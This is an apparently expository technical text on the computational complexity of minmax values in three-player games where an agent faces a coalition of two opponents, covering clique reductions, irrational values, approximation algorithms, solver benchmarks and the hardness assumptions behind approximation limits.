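The security value of the clique game is 1/k whether or not the network contains a clique. The agent can secure 1/k by always picking the same opponent and guessing a random label. A coordinated coalition can keep the agent from getting more by secretly drawing one random label and having both members answer with that label and the same vertex, since such answers never clash in any network. With k = 10, an operator can therefore certify 0.1 without looking at the network.

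In these games, the NP-hard part is finding out how much the coalition loses by having no shared random bits. If the graph has a 10-clique, independent opponents can do as much damage as coordinated ones, because the clique lets two opponents who draw separately avoid clashes. Without a 10-clique, the agent would get at least 0.1025 if it knew the opponents' probabilities.

The reduction also shows why a lower bound on the minmax value, which a certificate requires, is hard to prove. An analyst can prove that the value is at most 0.1 by publishing the opponents' strategies, which anyone can check by computing the agent's payoff from each of its 20 actions. But proving that the value is at least 0.1025 amounts to proving that the network contains no 10-clique. If short, easily checked proofs of this kind existed for every network and every clique size, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems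 in which a "no" answer has such a proof. Most researchers doubt that the two are equal. A reviewer who sees a minmax value quoted for a large game should therefore ask how the analyst bounded it from below.

The reduction concerns the difference between 0.1 and 0.1025, which few operators would care about. The proof doesn't rule out an efficient way to detect larger differences, such as the 0.25 between the two values of the two-letter game. If the largest clique has nine vertices, the opponents can use nine labels and hold the agent to 1/9, so the minmax value lies between 0.1025 and about 0.111. An operator who certifies 0.1 in that case understates the value by at most about 0.011.

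Software that searches for Nash equilibria may not find the minmax value. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes the coalition's optimal plan, called a team maxmin equilibrium, as the best Nash equilibrium for the team, and other equilibria can be much worse for it. In the two-letter game, suppose both sellers always avoid platform A and the buyer always orders on B. The buyer gets 1, and neither seller can reduce this by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A program that stopped at this equilibrium would report 1, but the game's minmax value is 3/4.

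### Irrational values

A variant of the purchasing game has an irrational minmax value. Each of two sellers lists its stock either in its own shop or on a shared marketplace, which opens only if both list there. The buyer orders from shop 1, shop 2 or the marketplace and gets 1 if the order goes through. If the sellers choose the marketplace with probabilities p and q, the buyer's three actions have expected payoffs 1 − p, 1 − q and pq.

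To keep both shop payoffs at or below v, each seller must choose the marketplace with probability at least 1 − v. The marketplace then pays the buyer at least (1 − v)². So v must be at least (1 − v)², and the smallest such v is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The sellers reach it when each chooses the marketplace with probability (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Hansen and colleagues present this game as a table of zeros and ones. Its security value is 1/3, which is rational because it is the optimal value of a linear program with rational data.

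Hansen and colleagues' value of 6 − 4√2 for their game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 needs a correction. In their printed table, the agent's first action earns 1 if both opponents play their first actions, its second action earns 2 if both play their second, and every other combination earns 0. The opponents can therefore hold the agent to 0 by playing different actions. The value is correct if the entries are the coalition's winnings instead of the agent's. Subtracting every entry from 2 then gives the agent's payoffs, and the minmax value becomes 4√2 − 4, or about 0.828 after rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

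With three players, the minmax value can be irrational if the agent has at least three actions, or if it has two actions and there are at least three different payoffs. Hansen and colleagues show that if the agent has only two actions and every payoff is 0 or 1, the minmax value is always 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. A computer can determine which in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

An operator can always round an irrational value down, and 0.38 is a valid lower bound for the marketplace game. It is harder to decide whether an irrational minmax value is above or below a given threshold, because the value may be extremely close to the threshold.

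### Comparing square roots

The *square-root-sum problem* asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. For example, √2 + √3 + √47 is about 10.0019, so three decimal places are enough to show that the sum exceeds 10. With more terms and larger numbers, the difference can be far smaller, and a computer must calculate enough digits to detect it. Nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits always suffices. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is a longstanding open question (Elder, 2026, *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*).

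*The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements* (Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, 2010) showed that comparing a three-player minmax value with a given fraction is at least as hard as this problem. A polynomial-time method for the comparison would therefore also settle the square-root question. OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming doesn't settle it because, as Elder explains, a linear constraint requiring a variable to be at least √2 would put the square root into the program's data.

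### The exact problem

Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen later proved, in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements* (2017), that with three or more players the comparison is equivalent to the *existential theory of the reals*. This is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Problems equivalent to it are called complete for the class ∃ℝ, which contains all of NP. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists the simplest form of the question, which is whether player 1's minmax value in a three-player game is at most 0.

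One direction of the equivalence is straightforward. The minmax value is at most α exactly when the opponents can choose probabilities for their actions such that each of the agent's actions earns at most α. With two opponents, these conditions are inequalities in products of two unknowns.

For the other direction, *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) adapts a construction of Hansen's to turn a system of equations into a game. It first rewrites the system so that every term is a product of one probability from each opponent. The agent then picks an equation and a sign, and its expected payoff is the left-hand side of that equation multiplied by that sign. If the opponents' probabilities solve every equation, the agent gets 0 whatever it picks. If they violate an equation, the agent can pick that equation and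 the sign that makes its payoff positive. So the minmax value is 0 exactly when the system has a solution.

Opponents who randomize independently may need irrational probabilities to hold the agent to its minmax value, even when that value is rational. Suppose two opponents each play "one" or "two". The agent can bet 1 that both play "one" or that they don't. It can also bet 1 on which opponent plays "one" if they differ, and this bet pays 0 if they match. To hold the agent to its minmax value, an expected payoff of 0, the opponents must both play "one" exactly half of the time, and the two ways of differing must be equally likely. If they randomize independently, each must therefore play "one" with probability 1/√2, or about 0.707. If they share a fair coin, they can both play "one" on heads and "two" on tails.

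The shared coin makes the problem easy because a coordinated coalition can choose the probability of each combination of actions directly. Each product of probabilities becomes a single unknown, so the equations become linear and a linear program can solve them. An independent coalition has to find values for its members' separate probabilities that multiply to the right products.

This is also why nobody has shown that the exact problem is in NP. Every "yes" answer would need a short proof, and the natural proof, the opponents' probabilities, may not have a short description. Even rational solutions to polynomial equations can take an enormous number of digits to write down. If one unknown equals 1/2 and each of the next 20 is the square of the one before, the last is 1 divided by a number with more than a million binary digits.

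Until recently, the best general upper bound on ∃ℝ was PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that ∃ℝ lies within the counting hierarchy. OpenAI released a similar proof in October 2026. The counting hierarchy contains the problems a computer could solve quickly if it could count the solutions of NP-type problems in one step, with these counts nested up to a fixed depth. The exact minmax problem is therefore no harder than this kind of counting, but counting solutions is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so analysts still have no fast way to compute the value.

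## Algorithms that approximate the minmax value

Unless P equals NP, no fast method computes the minmax value accurately for every three-player game. An analyst can still approximate it by accepting a larger error or a longer running time, and can sometimes compute it exactly when a player has few actions.

An *attack* is a choice of mixed strategies for the opponents. The agent's best-response payoff against any attack is an upper bound on the minmax value, so a method that only finds attacks gives no guarantee.

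### Searching short lists of actions

One method replaces a complicated mixed strategy with a uniform choice from a short list of actions, in which an action may appear several times. Lipton and Young showed in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that in a two-player game where the other player has n actions, a list of ln(n)/(2ε²) entries, rounded up, is enough to keep the player's loss to at most ε.

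The proof fills the list with random draws from the player's best mixed strategy. The list fails against one of the other player's actions if its average payoff against that action is more than ε worse than the value of the game. For each action, the probability of failure is below 1/n, so the expected number of actions against which the list fails is below 1. Therefore, at least one list fails against none of them.

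Hansen and colleagues apply this result twice. They start from the opponents' optimal strategies and replace the first opponent's strategy with a list, holding the second's fixed. This raises the agent's payoff by at most ε. Then they hold the list fixed and replace the second opponent's strategy in the same way. An algorithm that tries every pair of lists and computes the agent's best response to each therefore finds an attack within 2ε of the minmax value.

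Suppose each player has 100 actions and the analyst wants a total error of 0.1. Then ε is 0.05, and each opponent needs a list of 922 entries. The order of entries does not matter, so each opponent has about 6.2 × 10¹³⁹ possible lists, and there are about 3.8 × 10²⁷⁹ pairs of lists. The running time is quasi-polynomial, but its exponent is very large because it includes a factor of 1/ε².

An analyst can avoid most of this work by enumerating only one opponent's mixtures and using a linear program to find the other opponent's best strategy exactly for each one. Because only one opponent's mixtures are approximated, that approximation can use the whole error allowance of 0.1, so each mixture needs a list of only 231 entries. The analyst would still have to solve about 1.7 × 10⁸⁶ linear programs.

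Searching only lists of a fixed length would take polynomial time, but Hansen and colleagues show that this can fail completely. Suppose each of two opponents has 20 actions, and the agent bets on two actions of each opponent, winning 1 if both opponents play actions it bet on. The agent has 190 × 190 = 36,100 possible bets. If the opponents choose uniformly at random, the agent's expected payoff is 0.01. If each uses a list of only two actions, the agent can bet on those and always win, so a search over such lists would return 1.

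A finished search also gives a lower bound, which is the best attack's payoff minus the error. But a third party has no short way to check this bound, because it depends on every list the search tried and rejected.

### When the agent has few actions

The search shrinks greatly if the protected agent has only k actions. Shapley and Snow showed that a single opponent then needs at most k of its own actions. Hansen and colleagues extend this to two opponents by applying the result to each in turn. With the second opponent's optimal strategy fixed, the first can switch to a strategy that uses at most k actions without helping the agent, and then the second can do the same.

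The minmax value of the whole game is therefore the smallest minmax value among the subgames in which each opponent keeps k actions. For each subgame, a computer solves a system of polynomial inequalities in 2k unknowns to decide whether the opponents can keep the agent's payoff at or below a given threshold.

| Agent's actions | Subgames, with 100 actions per opponent | Time at a million subgames per second |
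|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 25 seconds |
| 3 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 hours |
| 5 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 180 years |

The last column overstates the speed, since exact methods for polynomial inequalities are slow even with ten unknowns. But for a buyer choosing among three places to order, this method is feasible when the list search is not.

The method bounds the value from both sides. If some subgame meets the threshold, its strategies are an attack. If none does, the minmax value is above the threshold, so an operator needs only one pass through the subgames to certify 0.4. The operator can locate the value to any precision by repeating the pass with different thresholds, halving the remaining interval each time.

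### When one opponent has few actions

Sometimes one of the two opponents has few actions, such as a seller that can only accept or refuse an order. Hansen and colleagues suggest laying a grid over that opponent's mixed strategies. Each grid point fixes the opponent's probabilities, and a linear program solves the remaining game between the agent and the other opponent.

Moving a probability of 0.01 from one action to another changes the agent's expected payoff by at most 0.01. For an opponent with two actions, 51 evenly spaced grid points are enough to put every mixed strategy within 0.01 of one of them. The cost rises quickly with the number of actions:

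| Opponent's actions | Linear programs for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51 |
| 3 | 2,346 |
| 5 | 9.4 million |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

In the two-letter game, if the first seller picks A with probability p, the buyer's payoff from the linear program is 1 − p(1 − p). The smallest value on the grid is 0.75, at p = 1/2, which proves that the minmax value is between 0.74 and 0.75.

Here a third party can check the lower bound. The dual of each linear program gives a mixed strategy for the agent, and the certificate consists of 51 such strategies. Each one guarantees the agent a payoff when the first opponent plays near its grid point, whatever the second opponent does. An agent that faces two independent opponents can therefore secure the minmax value while knowing the probabilities of only one of them, whereas so far we have assumed it knows both. In the two-letter game, a buyer that knows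 p can order on A with probability 1 − p and expect 1 − p(1 − p), which is never below 3/4.

### Relaxing the product

When both opponents have many actions, the analyst can work directly on the products of probabilities that make the problem hard. If the opponents play a₂ and a₃ with probabilities y(a₂) and z(a₃), the minmax value is the answer to this *bilinear program*:

minimise v

subject to Σ u₁(a₁, a₂, a₃) · y(a₂) · z(a₃) ≤ v for every a₁,

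where the sum runs over the opponents' actions, and y and z are probability distributions. Replacing each product y(a₂)z(a₃) with a single unknown w(a₂, a₃), and requiring only that w be a probability distribution over pairs of actions, gives the linear program for a coordinated coalition, whose answer is the security value.

Dropping a requirement like this is called a *relaxation*. It gives the opponents more freedom, so the value of the relaxed problem is never above the minmax value. The security value is the natural first lower bound, and an analyst can raise the bound by restoring part of the dropped requirement.

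In the two-letter game, let p and q be the probabilities that the sellers pick A, and let w stand for pq. The buyer gets 1 − w from A and p + q − w from B. The relaxation allows p = q = w = 1/2, which describes the shared coin. The buyer then gets 1/2 from either letter.

Splitting the problem once, into the cases p ≤ 1/2 and p ≥ 1/2, raises the lower bound from 1/2 to 2/3. In the first case pq is at most q/2, so the program can include the constraint w ≤ q/2, which rules out the shared coin. The sellers' best remaining choice is p = w = 1/3 and q = 2/3, which gives the buyer 2/3. The second case is symmetric and also gives 2/3.

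Splitting the range of q as well leaves four cases:

- If p and q are both at most 1/2, then pq is at most 1/4, so A pays at least 3/4.
- If both are at least 1/2, B pays at least 3/4 for the same reason.
- If p ≤ 1/2 ≤ q, then (1/2 − p)(q − 1/2) cannot be negative, which means that pq is at most (p + q)/2 − 1/4. The buyer's two payoffs then add up to at least 3/2, so the larger is at least 3/4.
- If q ≤ 1/2 ≤ p, the same argument applies with the sellers exchanged.

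The lower bound is now 3/4, which equals the payoff when each seller tosses a fair coin, so the calculation is finished.

*Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2025) describes the general procedure, which divides the possible probabilities into boxes and solves a relaxation in each to get a lower bound on the payoff. The constraints on the products of probabilities, known as McCormick envelopes, become tighter as the boxes shrink. If a box's lower bound is above the payoff of the best attack found so far, the solver discards the box because it cannot contain a better attack. It splits the remaining boxes further. Finding a good attack early lets the solver discard more boxes.

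The smallest lower bound over all the boxes holds for the whole game, even if the solver runs out of time. A third party can verify it by confirming that the boxes cover every pair of strategies and checking each box's bound with its dual solution. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so the certificate may be far longer than the payoff table.

Another way to tighten the relaxation is to add more products. *Semidefinite Programming for Min-Max Problems and Games* (Laraki and Lasserre, 2008) treats products of two, four, six or more unknowns as new unknowns, with a higher level of the hierarchy for each increase. The new unknowns must satisfy conditions that actual products always satisfy, such as that the average of a squared quantity cannot be negative. Each level is a *semidefinite program*, an extension of linear programming solvable in polynomial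 time to any fixed precision. The answers never fall from one level to the next, and they approach the minmax value from below.

The levels grow quickly. For two opponents with ten actions each, the second level has 8,854 unknowns and the third has 177,099. In Laraki and Lasserre's tests on games of three players with two actions each, the fourth level always gave the exact answer. But those tests computed Nash equilibria, for which the best possible value of the program is known in advance to be zero. The minmax value is not known in advance, so an analyst who stops early may not know how far it lies above the bound, though a test on the solution sometimes confirms that the bound is exact.

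### How large a game a solver can handle

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) compares four methods on randomly generated games, with 100 games of each size and a limit of one hour per game. It reports the coalition's payoff, which is 1 minus the protected agent's payoff. Its lower bounds therefore come from attacks by the coalition, while its upper bounds guarantee the agent a minimum payoff.

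The best results came from BARON, a commercial solver that uses branch-and-bound on the bilinear program or its equivalent for larger coalitions.

| Players, including the agent | Usually solved exactly | Lower bound above 70% of upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 15 actions each | up to 130 actions each |
| 4 | 5 actions each | up to 45 actions each |
| 5 | 5 actions each | up to 20 actions each |

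A ratio of 70% leaves a wide interval. If the best attack found gives the coalition 0.5, the coalition's true maximum could be as high as 0.71, so the agent's minmax value is between 0.29 and 0.5.

The security value often gives a better lower bound. Basilico and colleagues also computed what a coordinated coalition would win, and in large three-player games this averaged only about 1.15 times the winnings from the best attack BARON found. In the example, a coordinated coalition would win about 0.575, so the agent's minmax value is at least about 0.425. With 140 or 150 actions per player, BARON's upper bound was so high that the ratio fell almost to zero, but the linear program still gave a useful limit. An analyst who runs a general solver should therefore also compute the security value and report the higher of the two lower bounds.

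The search over short lists did poorly in the experiments. For games with more than 20 actions per player, it finished only when the allowed error was 1, which guarantees nothing. Basilico and colleagues slightly improve the analysis of the search, stating that lists of ln(n)/(2ε²) entries for every opponent keep the total error within ε. But a three-player game with ten actions per player and an error of 0.1 still requires more than 2⁸⁷ pairs of lists.

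A simpler method handled every size in the experiment. It fixes all the opponents' strategies except one, finds the best strategy for that opponent with a linear program, and repeats until nothing improves. In three-player games its attacks were almost as strong as BARON's. But the method gives no lower bound on the minmax value, and it can stop before reaching that value. In the two-letter game, if one seller picks A with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the buyer gets 0.76. Neither seller can lower this by changing its strategy alone, so the method stops there, although the minmax value is 0.75. Restarting from many random strategies makes a poor result less likely but does not rule it out.

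Random games are also easy tests. Černý and colleagues point out that they often have equilibria in which players use very few actions, and chose a more structured family for their own experiments. Their solver handled all 96 of those games, which had at most six players, while an older formulation ran out of time on 77. This is encouraging for branch-and-bound, although the solver was looking for Nash equilibria, not minmax values. Basilico and colleagues found the minmax problem much harder in one structured family, based on the traveller's dilemma, where BARON's bounds stayed far apart. A real payoff table will probably have some structure, so the sizes in the table above may be optimistic.

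### What a Nash equilibrium gives instead

Finding a Nash equilibrium between one agent and an independent coalition is easier than finding the agent's minmax value. In any such equilibrium, the agent best-responds to the coalition, so the coalition's strategies are an attack and the agent's payoff is an upper bound on that value.

*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient method for finding approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. In each cycle, the agent first best-responds to the coalition's current strategies. Each coalition member then shifts its probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers the agent's payoff fastest. Finally, the method solves a linear program to look for a mixed strategy for the agent that completes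 an approximate equilibrium, and the cycle repeats if there is none. The number of cycles is at most a polynomial in the size of the game, multiplied by 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can multiply the number of cycles by 16.

The method stops when no member can do noticeably more damage by changing its strategy alone, so the result depends on where it starts. If both sellers in the two-letter game start by always picking A, they stay there, because this is already an equilibrium, and the buyer's payoff is 1. If they instead start by picking A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, small simultaneous steps lead them towards picking each letter with probability 1/2, which gives the minmax value of 3/4.

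The ε⁴ in the bound becomes a problem when the error must be exponentially small, such as 2⁻ⁿ. Researchers classify the difficulty of this version using two classes of search problems that always have a solution a computer can check quickly. Problems in these classes cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP.

*PPAD* is the class of problems that reduce to finding the end of a path. The input describes a network of one-way links, in which every point has at most one link in and one link out, and gives a point where a path starts. The path must end somewhere, but the network can be exponentially larger than its description, and nobody knows a method that is always much faster than following the links.

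*CLS*, short for continuous local search, is a smaller class. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proved that it consists of the problems that gradient descent can solve on a bounded region by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. The paper also showed that these are exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. PLS is the class of problems solvable by making local improvements until none is left.

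Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium with exponentially small error in a game between one agent and a coalition is CLS-complete (among the hardest problems in the class CLS) when the coalition can have many members. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is CLS-complete even when the coalition has only two members. The proof uses the agent to force both members to play the same strategy, which turns a known CLS-complete problem about identical strategies into a game between one agent and a two-member coalition.

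The problem gets harder again when the protected side is also a team, as when an operator runs two purchasing agents that randomise separately. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, from June 2026, proved that finding an equilibrium with two players on each side is PPAD-complete. This holds even when the error shrinks only polynomially, a range in which the gradient method is efficient when the protected side is a single agent.

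| Sides | Task | Error | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | Nash equilibrium or minmax value | None | Polynomial time |
| One agent against two or more | Nash equilibrium | Polynomially small | Polynomial time (Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) |
| One agent against two or more | Nash equilibrium | Exponentially small | CLS-complete (Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025, for two) |
| Two against two | Nash equilibrium | Polynomially small | PPAD-complete (*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, 2026) |
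| One agent against two | Minmax value | Polynomially small | NP-hard (Hansen and colleagues, 2008) |

The result for two against two means that, unless P equals PPAD, no algorithm can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. It also helps explain earlier findings that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in such games. The proof leaves open whether the problem is easier when the allowed error is a constant, such as 0.01.

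## The assumptions behind the limits on approximation

Nobody has proved unconditionally that approximating the minmax value is hard. Each hardness result shows that a fast method would also solve another problem that researchers believe to be hard, so the conclusion depends on that belief. One of these beliefs, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. An operator who reports only the security value because "the minmax value is intractable" should therefore know which assumption that claim depends on.

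### Errors that shrink with the game

The hardness result for an error of 1/n^ε assumes only P ≠ NP. Every other assumption in this section implies P ≠ NP, so this is the safest of the hardness results, though P ≠ NP is still unproven. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider what researchers could study next if faster and faster algorithms were found, ending with the case where P = NP.

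The task is probably no longer NP-hard once a constant error, such as 0.01, is allowed. Searching over short lists of actions achieves any constant error in quasi-polynomial time, so if the task were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which few researchers expect. Evidence against a polynomial-time method therefore has to come from a problem that can itself be solved in quasi-polynomial time. Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin found such a problem in random networks.

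### Cliques hidden in random networks

In a random network, each pair of vertices is linked with probability p, independently of all other pairs. With a million vertices and p = 1/2, the largest clique that arises by chance has fewer than 40 vertices. Picking 100 vertices at random and adding every missing link between them plants a larger clique. The detection form of the *planted clique problem* is to decide whether a given network has had a clique planted in this way.

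Counting links doesn't reveal the planted clique, because each vertex has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500, and belonging to the clique adds only about 50. The known polynomial-time methods need a clique of roughly √n vertices, or about 1,000 here. A slower method tries every group of about 3 log₂ n vertices until it finds one inside the clique, then collects the vertices linked to all of that group. This takes quasi-polynomial time, but a million vertices contain about 10²⁷⁸ groups of 60.

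Eickmeyer and colleagues turn such a network into a three-player game. Each of the two opponents names a vertex. The agent can bet that the two vertices are not linked, and this bet also wins if both opponents name the same vertex. It can instead bet that a particular opponent's vertex belongs to a particular collection. Each collection is a random selection of about 2.5% of all vertices, and the number of collections is large but polynomial. A winning bet pays 1.

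If the network contains a planted clique, both opponents can draw their vertices from it at random, and they will almost always name linked vertices. With high probability, no collection contains more than 5% of the clique, and the minmax value is then at most 0.05.

Without a planted clique, the opponents' need to spread their choices conflicts with their need to name linked vertices. There are so many collections that any very small group of vertices fits entirely inside one of them, so an opponent who favours such a group loses to a bet on that collection. But opponents who spread their choices widely will often name unlinked vertices, because the network is random and has few links.

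Suppose the opponents could still hold the agent to 0.36. Then neither opponent gives any small group of vertices more than 36% of its probability, and the two opponents' chosen vertices lack a link at most 36% of the time. Consider the second opponent's vertices that lack a link to the first opponent's choice at most 60% of the time. These vertices have at least 40% of the second opponent's probability, since otherwise the overall rate would exceed 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They therefore form a large group, because no small group has more than 36%. If the second opponent chose uniformly from this group, the two chosen vertices would still lack a link at most 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, the first opponent's vertices that link to at least 5% of this group have at least 1 − 0.6/0.95, or about 37%, of its probability, so they also form a large group. The network therefore has two large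 groups with links between at least 5% of their pairs. If p is small enough, a random network almost never has two such groups.

With smaller collections and sparser networks, the minmax value can be made arbitrarily close to 0 when there is a clique, and is otherwise at least a value close to (3 − √5)/2, or 0.382. An estimate with an error below about 0.19, half of that gap, would therefore be enough to determine whether there is a clique. For a method that errs in only one direction, such as a search for attacks or a procedure that returns certificates, any error below 0.38 would be enough.

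The number 0.382 solves v = (1 − v)², the same equation as in the marketplace game with an irrational value. Suppose a network has one hub linked to every vertex and no other links. If each opponent names the hub with probability 0.382 and otherwise picks a vertex at random, both miss the hub with probability 0.618², which is again 0.382. Eickmeyer and colleagues use this network to show that their construction cannot prove a larger gap. They leave open whether a fast method could achieve an error between 0.19 and 0.5, the error an analyst can guarantee by always answering 1/2.

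The security value of this game is close to 0 with or without the clique. A coordinated coalition can secretly draw a random link and have its members name the two ends. The bet on unlinked vertices then fails, and a named vertex falls in any given collection with a probability of only about that collection's share of all vertices. An operator who certifies the security value may therefore understate the minmax value by more than 0.3 and have no known fast way to find out.

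Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time*, consider the assumption's main weakness to be its reliance on random inputs, because typical instances of a hard problem are often easy. The reduction also needs sparser networks than the usual p = 1/2, for which the same argument gives a gap of 0.268 and so covers errors only up to about 0.13. *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Applications* (2021) proposes a stronger assumption, that finding a planted clique takes time n to a power proportional to log n. If that is true, no algorithm can improve on the list search by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

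### Agents with few actions

When the agent has only k actions and each opponent has n, the subgame method computes the agent's minmax value in time that grows roughly as n^(2k). An algorithm would be far more useful if k affected only a separate factor of the running time, as in F(k) · n², where F may be any computable function. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if it has an algorithm of this kind for some fixed power of n, and FPT is the class of such problems. If the agent has five actions and each opponent has 100, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ · n² steps needs 320,000 steps, while the subgame method has to go through 5.7 × 10¹⁵ subgames.

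Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. The class *W[1]* is this theory's counterpart to NP, and finding a k-clique is one of its hardest problems. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm finds k-cliques in time F(k) · n^c for a fixed c. The clique reduction of Hansen and colleagues produces an agent with 2k actions and a gap of 1/(4k²) (0.01 for an agent with ten actions). Neither the number of actions nor the gap depends on the size of the network, so an algorithm of this kind for the minmax value would give one for finding k-cliques.

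If every payoff is 0 or 1, comparing the minmax value with a threshold is also in W[1], so this restricted problem is W[1]-complete.

The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] allows the exponent to grow slowly with k. A running time of n^√k would be a big improvement on the subgame method, because for k = 100 it would reduce the exponent from 200 to 10. Hansen and colleagues needed a stronger assumption to exclude such a running time.

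### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed

*3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that, for some constant ε > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(εn) in the worst case. This conjecture is called the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

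The hypothesis limits how fast cliques can be found because three-colouring can be turned into a clique problem. A network of 100 points can be divided into ten groups of ten, each with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 colourings. A new network has one vertex for each valid colouring of each group, at most 590,490 in all, and links two vertices if they belong to different groups and their colourings do not clash. A 10-clique in the new network is a valid colouring of the old one. An algorithm that found k-cliques in n^√k steps would finish in about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps, whereas exhaustive search would have to try about 5 × 10⁴⁷ colourings. In general, a clique algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than k would solve three-colouring, and hence 3-SAT, faster than the hypothesis allows. The clique reduction extends this limit to the minmax value. If the hypothesis holds, computing that value also requires an exponent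 proportional to k, written n^Ω(k), and the subgame method is essentially optimal for payoffs of 0 and 1.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found another on October 16 with no human input. Both run in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). The factor log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so no constant ε satisfies the hypothesis. But it shrinks very slowly. Before counting the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰.

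Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's method in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. The method embeds the formula in a family of counting problems that depend on a numerical parameter. When the parameter is zero, the answer is the number of ways to satisfy the formula. At certain other values, the variables split into groups that a computer can count almost separately. The answer is a polynomial in the parameter, so the computer can calculate its value at zero from its values and slopes at the easy settings.

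The refutation removed the argument that computing the minmax value requires n^Ω(k) time, but it doesn't speed up any real calculation. A day after the announcement, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could hold. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, it guarantees an improvement over exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

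It does not settle the planted clique problem either. The usual formula for a clique search has conditions whose length grows with the size of the graph, while the new algorithms need conditions of fixed length. Breaking the long conditions into short ones adds so many variables that the new algorithms would be slower than trying small groups of vertices.

### What replaces the hypothesis

Hansen and colleagues' proof still shows that if finding k-cliques takes n^Ω(k) time, so does approximating the minmax value. One option is to assume the condition, as *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) does for a different problem. That paper notes that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not yield a k-clique algorithm fast enough to refute this assumption. In November 2026 Vassilevska Williams and Zamir found a faster clique algorithm,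 which refuted a conjecture about the exact exponent. The n^Ω(k) assumption is unaffected, because their exponent is still proportional to k, with a smaller constant.

Others prefer to derive the bound from a single assumption that supports many results. Brunner and colleagues recommend the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^c) for any constant c below 1, though it allows smaller savings in the exponent. The October algorithms do not come close to refuting it.

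Nearly all of the minmax bound follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Suppose a method approximated the minmax value in time n^√k. Dividing a network of s points into √s groups of √s points and building the clique network as before gives at most √s · 3^√s vertices. With k = √s, the method would therefore decide three-colouring in time 2 to a power of order √s × s^(1/4) = s^(3/4). Brunner and colleagues show that the hypothesis rules out such a running time. The same calculation excludes n^(k^0.99), but not n^(k/log k), which would reduce the exponent by only a logarithmic factor. The argument still works if the running time has an extra factor F(k), provided that F grows no faster than 2 to some fixed power of k.

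Szeider's *k×k Clique Hypothesis* restores the full bound. It concerns graphs with k² vertices arranged in k rows of k, and the problem is to decide whether some clique takes one vertex from each row. Trying every choice means checking kᵏ combinations, or ten billion for k = 10. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm improves on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports Szeider's proof that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can find k-cliques in F(k) · n^o(k) time, where o(k) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than k. The clique reduction extends this bound to the minmax value. According to Brunner and colleagues, the faster clique algorithm of November does not contradict the hypothesis, because it changes only a constant in the exponent on these grids.

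Molter's own approach assumes only FPT ≠ W[1]. It describes a choice of k vertices in about k log₂ n bits and builds an instance of another problem whose difficulty depends on the number of bits. If the exponent in a solver's running time grew slowly enough with that number, the solver would take time at most about n on large instances, and k-clique would be fixed-parameter tractable. Molter recovers many old bounds for graph problems this way.

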